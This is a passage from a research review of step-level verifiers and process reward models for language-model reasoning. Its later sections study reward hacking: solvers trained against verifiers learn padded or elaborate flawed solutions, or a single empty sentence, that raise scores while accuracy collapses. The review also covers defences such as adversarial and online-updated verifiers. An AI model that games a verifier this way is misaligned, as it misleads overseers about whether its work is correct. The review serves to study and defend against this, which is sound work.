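| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics verifier did at least as well as the one trained on programs, but its mathematical training may not be the reason. A 72-billion-parameter model has already learned a lot about programming, and Chen and colleagues don't report how well it chooses without verifier training. The mathematics data may also have had more accurate labels, because the researchers kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. More accurate labels could have compensated for training on a different subject.

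### FoVer: labels from proof-checking programs

The widest test of transfer starts from formal problems. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, a method that uses proof-checking programs to label each step. The researchers wanted to get accurate labels without human annotators and to find out whether a verifier trained on symbols could judge ordinary prose.

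Half of the training data comes from logic problems. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write solutions in symbols, and a logic solver called Z3 checks whether a step's premises could be true while its conclusion is false. If they can't, the step is valid. Suppose a problem states A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A step that derives B from A and "if A then B" passes. A step that then derives C from B and "if A then B" fails because C, though true, doesn't follow from those premises.

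The other half comes from grade-school word problems. A larger Llama model translates the solutions into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant. Isabelle then checks each step, assuming all the others are correct. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake therefore counts as correct, whereas Chi and Wang label every step after the first error as wrong.

FoVer's errors are natural, because nobody asked the models to make them, although some of those in the word problems may come from the translation. The verifiers train on steps written in formal language and labelled by proof-checking programs. They learn from one step at a time with cross-entropy. FoVer therefore tests whether formally labelled data is useful for training and provides no evidence about matched pairs.

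Kamoi and colleagues trained each verifier on 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. On 12 benchmarks, a verifier built on Llama then chose among five solutions by Llama, and one built on Qwen chose among five by Qwen. The subject therefore changed, but the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same. The table shows the gains in percentage points over using the same language model as a verifier without extra training, and over choosing a solution at random. The gains are averaged by type of task from the published scores.

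| Task (number of benchmarks) | Llama, over untrained verifier | Llama, over random choice | Qwen, over untrained verifier | Qwen, over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Logic in prose (2) | 6.2 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Natural language inference (2) | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics (1) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Puzzles about schedules, swapped objects and word order (3) | 3.1 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
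| All 12 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 58.8% for Llama and from 61.6% to 63.3% for Qwen. The gains were small for Llama in mathematics and for Qwen in natural language inference. Qwen's results in logic also look weaker when compared with random choice, because the untrained verifier did worse than chance and training on 20,000 steps of formal logic, along with the proofs, raised it to little better than chance.

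Results on any single benchmark deserve little weight, because Kamoi and colleagues used at most 250 questions from the larger benchmarks. In July 2026 they published a revised version, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, which repeats the test with seven solutions per question. Llama's result on MMLU-Pro went from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 2.0. Qwen gained nothing in natural language inference, but the other averages still rose.

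FoVer also tested mathematics verifiers outside mathematics. On the eight other benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 61.4%, about the same as random choice (61.2%), while the Qwen verifier trained with FoVer averaged 63.1%. This fits the *VersaPRM* results. But the better of two Llama verifiers trained on mathematics averaged 61.5%, well above random choice (57.7%) and not far below the Llama verifier trained with FoVer (63.4%). Mathematical training evidently carries over in some cases, but two base models are too few to determine when.

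All these figures are based on final answers, so they may not show an improvement in judging steps. Kamoi and colleagues read cases where the untrained verifier had chosen a solution with the right answer and FoVer had chosen one with a wrong answer. In many of them, the untrained verifier's choice contained incorrect steps. Measured more directly, against the step labels in ProcessBench, the AUROC for telling correct steps from incorrect ones rose from 66.5% to 75.9% for Llama and from 75.6% to 87.6% for Qwen. These are the clearest gains in the study, though Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on ordinary mathematical solutions, scored 95.3%.

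Formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step harmlessly rounds 245/45 to 5.44 while finding a whole number between two bounds. The Llama verifier gave this step a score of 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after. A proof checker correctly rejects the claim that 245/45 equals 5.44, but a reader of ordinary mathematics would accept it.

More varied training data did not always help. In the first version of the study, Llama verifiers trained on only one of the two formal tasks scored 79.2% and 83.5% on ProcessBench, while the verifier trained on both scored 75.9%. In the revised version, combining the tasks improved results on unfamiliar subjects, but training on one task worked better for problems of that type.

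### Signs of error inside the model

FoVer's verifiers are language models, so they already have some knowledge of the subjects they are tested on. The detector in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, by Zhao and colleagues at Meta, has no such knowledge, because its input is the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B as it generates each step, not the text of the solution.

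The researchers replaced part of each layer of the model with a transcoder, a network that approximates the original part's output using only a few active features at a time. People can often tell what each feature responds to. The researchers then traced which features influenced the next token and how strongly, which gave them a graph for every step. They trained a simple classifier on statistics of these graphs, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, to predict whether a step was wrong.

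They trained the classifier on true/false expressions, arithmetic exercises and GSM8K, separately and together. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training data | Tested on true/false expressions | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
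| Best simple baseline | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

In five of the six transfers, the classifier did worse than a simple baseline, such as the model's own confidence in its output. In two transfers it scored below 50%, meaning it tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than incorrect ones. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, except on the true/false expressions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different signatures in different domains. Another possibility is that the computation itself differs between domains. If a step in a word problem normally had twice as many active features as a step in an arithmetic exercise, a cut-off learned from arithmetic would give nearly all the word-problem steps the same label, even if errors changed the computation in the same way in both. The experiment covers only one model, and a classifier built on graph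 statistics has little in common with a verifier that reads text. But the practical lesson matches that of *VersaPRM*, which is that a detector works best on subjects that were in its training data.

### When a reasoning model writes the solutions

Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, trying approaches, checking results and going back. Most training data for process reward models comes from models that write short, orderly solutions. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, could guide both kinds of model, using only mathematics problems.

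At each step, the model wrote five possible continuations, each ending at a blank line. The verifier scored them, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution. The table compares the accuracy of a single unguided attempt with that of a guided one.

| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
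| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |

Dontsov and colleagues report relative gains of up to about 75% for the standard models and relative losses of up to 14% for the reasoning models. DeepSeekMath's gain of about 75% on MinervaMath is only 8.5 percentage points, and no reasoning model lost more than 5 points.

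On OlympiadBench, guidance raised the accuracy of the DeepSeek-R1 model by 17.5 points, which contradicts the general finding and is the largest gain in the table. This is also the only case in which one guided attempt did better than four unguided attempts, even though the four were scored as correct if any of them was right (32% for this model). The figure is suspicious and may be a mistake. If it is correct, the verifier does not always fail with reasoning models.

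The losses may come as much from the method of guidance as from the verifier's judgement. A reasoning model can make a mistake, correct it two lines later and still reach the right answer. A verifier is right to give the mistaken step a low score, but always choosing the highest-scoring continuation may steer the model away from the exploring and checking that make it accurate. The model's drafts also contain many short paragraphs, so a "step" may be an incomplete piece of reasoning.

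The verifier did help DeepSeekMath, which had also gone through reinforcement learning but doesn't write long drafts. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the drafting style causes the trouble, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the verifier responds to

To find out why the verifier failed, Dontsov and colleagues examined its internal activity in two ways, starting with linear probes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted here to predict the verifier's final score. If a probe predicts the score well at an early layer, the score depends largely on information that is available after only a few layers.

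The researchers fitted probes at every layer, using 12,000 steps from each model. For the standard models, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and probes on the second half of the network predicted best. For the reasoning models, the probes explained over 60% of the variation in scores by the second layer. Dontsov and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier judges reasoning drafts by superficial features.

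That is plausible, since a second layer can hardly have checked any algebra. But the probe result doesn't show which information the probe uses. The measure also depends on how much the scores vary. If reasoning drafts mix full calculations with fragments such as "Wait, is that correct?", and the verifier scores the fragments differently, an early layer could predict much of the variation just by telling the two apart, even if the verifier checks the calculations carefully.

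The researchers next trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature in this verifier responded to words such as "remainder", "slope" and "perimeter".

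Dontsov and colleagues searched a middle layer for features that were more active on text by reasoning models. They gave each feature the score

a_R / (a_R + a_S),

where a_R is its average activity per token on text by reasoning models and a_S is the same for standard models. They kept features that scored above 0.7, meaning at least 2.3 times as active on the reasoning models' text, and that did so consistently across models and benchmarks. Fifty features passed. Ten of them responded to mathematical content or the way people write about it. The other 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters.

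The 80% figure covers only the 50 selected features, which make up about 0.15% of the dictionary at one layer, so it does not measure how much of what the verifier responds to is formatting. The selection also favoured formatting from the start. Both groups of models answered questions from the same benchmarks, so features for mathematical content should be about equally active on both groups' solutions, and the search would discard them. The remaining features reflect differences in how the two groups write, and much of that difference is layout.

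It is also unclear whether the 40 features affect the scores. One way to test this is to switch features off and see what changes. Zhao and colleagues did this in one example, where Llama multiplied by 7 too early while evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). When they suppressed a single feature associated with multiplication, the model added first and got the right answer. Dontsov and colleagues report no such test for the formatting features, so their evidence shows that the verifier detects the style of reasoning models but only suggests that this style affects its scores.

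They acknowledge that they studied only one verifier and three reasoning models, and other results are more favourable. Chen and colleagues tested the mathematics verifier on programs written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Selecting programs with the verifier beat taking a single sample on three of four benchmarks, though majority voting gave most of the same improvement. *VersaPRM* gave a slight gain over voting when DeepSeek-R1 answered law questions. In both cases the verifier ranked finished solutions and did not intervene while the model was writing them, which may be why it did no harm.

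Kwon and colleagues did intervene during the writing. They report that their verifier, which was trained on planted errors and then on its own failures, still helped when stronger reasoning models answered a subset of their questions. Their system requires every solver to state one relation per step in a fixed form, so solutions can't differ much in style. A developer who can't retrain a verifier for each new solver might get some of the same benefit by converting solutions to a common format before scoring them, as long as the conversion doesn't repair or add errors.

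### Transfer tests of pair-trained verifiers

Few of these results involve matched pairs. The most direct evidence that the skill carries over to another subject is still Chi and Wang's finding that training on pairs in formal logic made a verifier better at judging mathematical solutions, though its score remained low. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM, which is built on a Qwen model, also helped choose among a Llama model's solutions, but the tests scored only final answers.

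Zhang and colleagues tested GPRM, a four-billion-parameter verifier trained on planted errors without a pairwise loss, on a benchmark of right and wrong responses in several subjects. Guessing would score about 0.50. GPRM scored 0.71 on MATH, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.65 on programming and 0.58 on GPQA's science questions. An eight-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored 0.70, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.57 respectively, so GPRM's clear advantage is in programming. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from the planted errors, as with GPRM's results in mathematics.

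*VersaPRM* tested what planted errors contribute and found that adding corrupted copies of correct solutions to the training data did not significantly improve the verifier. The correct originals were presumably still in the training set, which would in effect make these matched pairs, though the loss treated each solution separately. The set also already contained about 47,000 solutions with natural errors, so the planted ones may have added little new information. A fairer test would use a subject with no natural errors to train on, which is also where a developer would have the most reason to plant errors.

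## Does a verifier hold up when models are trained against it?

The hardest test of a verifier is to use its scores as the reward for training another model. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring solutions more common, including those that score highly only because the verifier is wrong about them, and a fixed set of matched pairs doesn't change in response. A new subject or a new solver also produces unfamiliar solutions, but doesn't select for the verifier's mistakes.

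A short calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible model under that objective writes solution y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, r(y) is the verifier's score, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model produces some worthless text once in a million attempts. The verifier scores that text 1.0 and everything else 0.8. If τ = 0.01, the worthless text ends up about 485 times as common as everything else combined. Best-of-N with 100 samples would meet it on only about one question in 10,000, so the ceiling that false acceptances place on Best-of-N understates the danger in training. Actual training may never come across something so rare, but it can get there gradually if partial versions of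 the text also score a little higher.

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but makes the model worse at its real task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this using the share p of outputs that the verifier accepts and the share q of accepted outputs that are wrong, so the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, this share falls from 0.40 to 0.32. In the paper's experiments, correctness fell throughout training when q started at 0.5, but rose along with acceptance when q started at 0.1. Researchers couldn't tell which was happening from the verifier's record of training alone, because the same record is possible whether correctness rises or falls.

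### Accurate on average or never fooled

*On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between a verifier that is usually right and one that people can trust under repeated use. In the paper's model, a verifier takes the question and the steps so far and outputs whether the latest step follows. The learner chooses from K candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect.

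Their weaker goal is "simple verification". Solutions come from a fixed source, and the verifier must approve every step of a sound solution and correctly locate the first error in a flawed one. It may fail on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs

(1/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions. The reason is that a candidate with an error rate above ε is unlikely to agree with that many random examples. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, about 1,850 solutions are enough.

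This guarantee ends once a solver responds to the verifier's feedback. If the verifier rejects step 4, the solver can rewrite that step until a version passes. Because of this feedback, the revised solutions no longer come from the original source.

"Trustable verification" is the stronger goal. On all but a share ε of problems, the verifier must be sound, meaning it accepts no flawed solution, however the solver arrived at it. It must also be complete, meaning it accepts all or most correct solutions. The amount of data needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has.

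| Goal | What the learner sees | Examples needed grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors on solutions from a fixed source | Sound and flawed solutions, with the first error marked | log K |
| No flawed solution accepted, when each problem has few correct solutions | Every correct solution and every wrong next step | log K (counting problems) |
| No flawed solution accepted, when each problem may have many correct solutions | One random correct solution per problem | K, in the worst case |

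The flawed examples in the second row resemble matched pairs because each follows a correct solution up to some point and then takes a wrong step. Every flawed solution must diverge from the correct ones at some step, so a verifier that rejects all of these wrong steps will reject every flawed solution to that problem. But the proof needs every possible wrong step, and a set of matched pairs contains only a handful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token steps. The definition also counts a valid solution as wrong if it isn't on the list of correct ones.

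The gap between log K and K is large. With a million candidates, a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions may need more than 250,000 examples before it is reliably sound. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a case in which each candidate rejects a different group of solutions, so each correct example rules out only one candidate. In the same case, a single flawed example would identify the right candidate. This is a reason to be cautious about learning soundness from correct solutions alone and, at least in this case, a good reason to include flawed ones.

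A sequel, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed source. The verifier judges solutions one at a time and learns the right verdict after each, and an opponent may choose the solutions. If the verifier follows the majority of the remaining candidate verifiers, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates it makes at most about 20 mistakes. With K candidates, a verifier that may never accept a flawed step can make as many as K − 1 mistakes, all of them wrong rejections. Allowing one false acceptance can sometimes reduce the total from K − 1 to one.

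The sequel also proves that training a verifier on fixed data can be much worse than training it interactively, even with the same number of examples. A verifier that wrongly rejects a sound step can send the solver towards flawed steps that hardly appear in the fixed data but would appear in interactive training. This is a theoretical case for updating a verifier as the solver responds to it, but it assumes that someone can always supply the right verdict.

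### Two process reward models under pressure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a process reward model (PRM) supplies the only reward. They first edited solutions from ProcessBench, without training any model. Some edits left the reasoning intact, while others introduced a false assumption or separated the solution from its question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter versions of two PRMs.

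| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly changed the scores, but the models detected corrupted logic unevenly. It is unclear whether Qwen or Skywork is better at noticing that a solution is paired with the wrong question. Qwen has the larger average drop in the table, but according to the paper's text, Skywork penalizes the mismatch reliably and Qwen mostly misses it. The averages may also understate detection, because the score of an already flawed solution has little room to drop.

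Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver on the 2024 AIME problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper combines these two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

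In the Skywork run, the solver learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing their content:

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. This figure applies only to Skywork. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero. The earlier test did not reveal this problem because rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. A verifier can be insensitive to ordinary variation in style and still reward an unusual style that a model learns during training.

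In the Qwen run, the solver ended up writing the same sentence every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error. The researchers used the lowest step score from this PRM as the score for the whole solution, so adding a step could lower the score but never raise it, and stopping at once was the safest choice.

Failure was likely in this setting because the solver got at most about one AIME problem in 30 right, which left few correct solutions for any verifier to reward. A stronger solver on easier problems might have improved for a while before it found an exploit. Still, a dependable verifier would have kept the reward low, and these two did not. Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. They found it easily for the smallest PRM but not for the Qwen PRM.

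These PRMs were not trained on answer-matched pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how a verifier trained that way would do. Such training might help with elaborate nonsense. It would probably not help with the empty sentence, because both halves of an answer-matched pair are complete solutions, and the verifier never has to reject one for not reaching an answer. Checking the final answer would catch the empty sentence.

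### Padding and reordering

The results are less reassuring for edits that leave the reasoning intact. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark, applied three kinds of edit to 4,687 solutions. The edits added steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

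| Process reward model | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow's stability is worth little, because its scores barely correlated with correctness in the first place (0.10).

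The Qwen model's reaction to restated steps seems to contradict its indifference to wordier text in *Reward Under Attack*. One reason may be that the wordier versions there had the same number of steps. Another is the way step scores become a total. Shihab and colleagues appear to average them, and adding m steps to a solution of k steps then changes the total by

(m/(k + m)) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps).

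Suppose the verifier gives the pen solution's two steps 0.3 for 12 × 8 = 98 and 0.9 for the subtraction, an average of 0.6. Adding two harmless restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.75, though the false product is still there. The minimum stays at 0.3. Using the minimum therefore stops padding from raising the score, but it rewards a solver for writing as little as possible, as the Qwen run showed.

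The benchmark's edits don't adapt to the verifier, so they show what a solver could exploit but not what it would learn to do. The researchers also determined correctness from final answers, so solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning count as correct. The best of their simple defences combined the PRM's score with that of a general-purpose model and reached an AUROC of only 0.72 at recognizing edited solutions.

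### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that choosing the most accurate verifier to avoid these failures can backfire. Their verifiers check final answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, comparing each with a reference answer. Fine-tuning one verifier raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But a solver trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged only 55.6% on mathematics tests before reward hacking set in, compared with 57.3% for a solver trained with the original.

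Empty characters and garbled text could fool all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were more robust, and one of them showed no sign of reward hacking when used in training. FAPO's detector also writes out its analysis, but it affects the reward only for solutions whose answers have already passed a check, which limits what a solver can gain by fooling it.

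*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) measures the damage from training against a weak verifier exactly, using a task where the true quality of an explanation can be computed. In this task, small programs allow or block an action based on ten features of a request, and a four-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by naming the features that mattered. The researchers first measured how often each of several deliberately weakened verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations. They then trained the model against these verifiers while recording its true score, which started at 0.731.

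| What the verifier rewards | Worse explanation preferred, before training | Verifier's score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right features | 0% | – | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Covering the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

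The second and third verifiers ignored irrelevant features, so the model learned to name as many features as possible, sometimes eight where three were enough. The verifier that checked only the decision was no better than chance at comparing explanations, but it did less harm because every explanation soon received full marks. After that, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

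A verifier's error rate therefore matters less than whether it overrates something the solver can easily produce. Repeat runs confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Matched pairs could be used for a similar test before training, by measuring how often a verifier prefers the flawed half. The test can detect only flaws that someone thought to include, and Arunkumar and colleagues had included padded explanations.

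Using a stronger verifier helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that grade medical and scientific answers against written criteria, much as the rubric reward model of Mang and colleagues does for mathematics. Training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200, while training with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, was still improving when the run ended. But throughout training, the stronger judge gave credit for some criteria that a panel of reference models rejected.

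### A generator that learns to fool the verifier

If a verifier is weak because its training examples are fixed, a developer can keep producing new ones that target its current mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does this for general reward models and reports that they become harder to hack. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to reasoning steps. Its method, APRM, is a game between two eight-billion-parameter Llama models. A generator rewrites a correct step from a worked MATH solution, and a verifier judges the result. A program determines whether the rewritten step is wrong, and both models are rewarded based on that result.

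| Rewritten step | Verifier's verdict | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator gets the highest reward for planting an error that the verifier misses. An error that the verifier catches still gets a higher reward than a step left correct. Di and colleagues also trained a generator to write convincing mistakes, but against a fixed reward model.

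The generator's errors became subtler over time. In one problem, a die has two odd and four even faces, and its numbers change after the first roll according to whether that roll was odd or even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule for changing the numbers. By step 3,000 it correctly calculated the chance of rolling a 2 as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. But it then took a plain average, although an even first roll is twice as likely, and got 1/4 instead of 2/9.

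Each model minimizes

L = L_PPO + τ KL(π‖π₀) − c H(π).

L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that raises the expected reward while limiting the size of each update. KL(π‖π₀) measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π₀. The entropy H(π) is high when the model's outputs are varied, so this term discourages the generator from repeating one trick. τ and c are weights. Half of the verifier's examples are original steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the verifier can still detect old errors. The verifier learns from one step at a time, without a pairwise loss, but the original and rewritten steps follow the same question and the same earlier steps. Each example ends with the original or rewritten step, so the final answer isn't used.

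Two models that adapt to each other can also go round in circles. To dampen this, Juneja and colleagues replace the usual update with

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η(2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)),

where z stands for the parameters of both models, F for the gradients of their losses, and η for the step size. The previous gradient acts as a correction. They prove that this converges quickly to an equilibrium, a point where neither model gains by changing alone. The proof needs the penalties to outweigh the influence that each model has on the other's reward, which the paper doesn't establish, and it doesn't carry over directly to the weights of a neural network. The authors themselves don't claim to find the equilibrium. The practical evidence is better. Without the corrected update, average accuracy with one solver fell from 85.2% to 79.2%, and without the entropy term it fell to 80.9%.

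### What adversarial training gained

The researchers used the trained verifier to guide four solvers as they wrote their solutions. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best comparison verifier, ReST-MCTS, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems outside the training distribution. The individual scores in the paper give smaller gains:

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Average |
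|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| AIME 2025 and AMC | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| All five benchmarks | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The plain average is 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The reported 5.3 is closer to the result for OlympiadBench. At least one of the paper's averages must be wrong. It puts APRM 12.6 points ahead for Gemma-3-27B, but APRM never leads by more than 6.4 points on any single benchmark. The paper's claim that ReST-MCTS gets worse with larger solvers depends on that average.

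The pattern of results is still encouraging. The verifier gained most on harder problems and did no better on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to its training data. It also beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points on SciBench, a set of university science problems.

One experiment used the verifier as a reward for training Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems. The model averaged 49.8% on the five benchmarks with a final-answer reward, 52.5% with ReST-MCTS and 56.9% with APRM. Accuracy rose during training, the opposite of what happened to the solvers in *Reward Under Attack*. But it also rose with ReST-MCTS, an ordinary verifier trained on fixed data, so this run did not optimize hard enough against either verifier to show which one resists hacking. The generator was also never trained to produce some of the exploits that a solver might find. The program requires a rewritten step to be between half and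 twice the length of the original and to share most of its wording, which rules out an empty sentence like the one the Qwen PRM rewarded.

Training took 72 GPU-hours, modestly more than the 60 for ReST-MCTS. The method needs worked solutions to start from, but nobody had to label the steps.

A bigger concern is that some labels may be wrong. The program compares the rewritten step with the original by simplifying formulas, evaluating them, and looking for illegal operations, mismatched units and theorems used outside their conditions. According to the published formula, a step counts as wrong only if it fails every check, so a plain miscalculation such as 12 × 8 = 98 would not count. Presumably failing one check is enough, but then the program can mistake a different true statement for an error. For example, if "12 boxes hold 96 pens" were rewritten as "half of the boxes hold 48 pens", a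 numerical comparison would find a mismatch even though both are true.

The finished verifier often missed theorems used outside their conditions. For example, it accepted a proof that reached a true conclusion by applying Jensen's inequality where the function isn't concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too small to produce such errors. The program might also have failed to recognize them, in which case the generator would have received no reward for producing them. This gap is serious because neglected preconditions were the most common flaw in the solutions with right answers that Mang and colleagues studied.

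### Updating the reward model during training

In APRM, the verifier adapts to a generator and not to the solver that will later train against it. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the reward model while the solver is training. Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, a reference answer and the solution. At each step of training:

1. The solver writes 16 solutions to each question, and the reward model scores them.
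2. The solver learns from these scores in the usual way.
3. A rule-based checker picks out a solution with the right answer.
4. A language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong.
5. The reward model trains on the two solutions with the pairwise loss.

The checker works well for selecting correct solutions. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were right. But 204 of the 738 it rejected were also right, usually because it failed to parse the answer's format. Labeling the solver's rejected solutions as flawed would introduce many false labels. Solutions with a deliberately changed answer are much safer to label as flawed.

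The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The figures for Qwen before training and with a fixed reward model are recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper's printed averages don't match them.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
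| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With a fixed reward model, the Qwen solver's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 after about 120 steps and its accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updates did not make training unstable, which is a common worry when the reward model changes.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test was about the same before the updates (89.4%) and during them (around 89.7%), so the test results did not indicate that one version would ruin the solver and the other would not.

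Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse, but it improved on the rule-based checker by only half a point and can't work without that checker. It also requires rewriting solutions and training a second model at every step. It is not entirely clear why the updates work. The flawed examples are correct solutions rewritten to contain flaws, not the solver's own exploits, so the updates must discourage the exploits indirectly.

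Hong and colleagues' pairs are also the opposite of answer-matched, since one solution always has the right answer and the other never does. The reward model also has access to the reference. The updates therefore preserve its ability to check answers, but a solver could still earn full reward for flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### Fresh labels for answer-matched pairs

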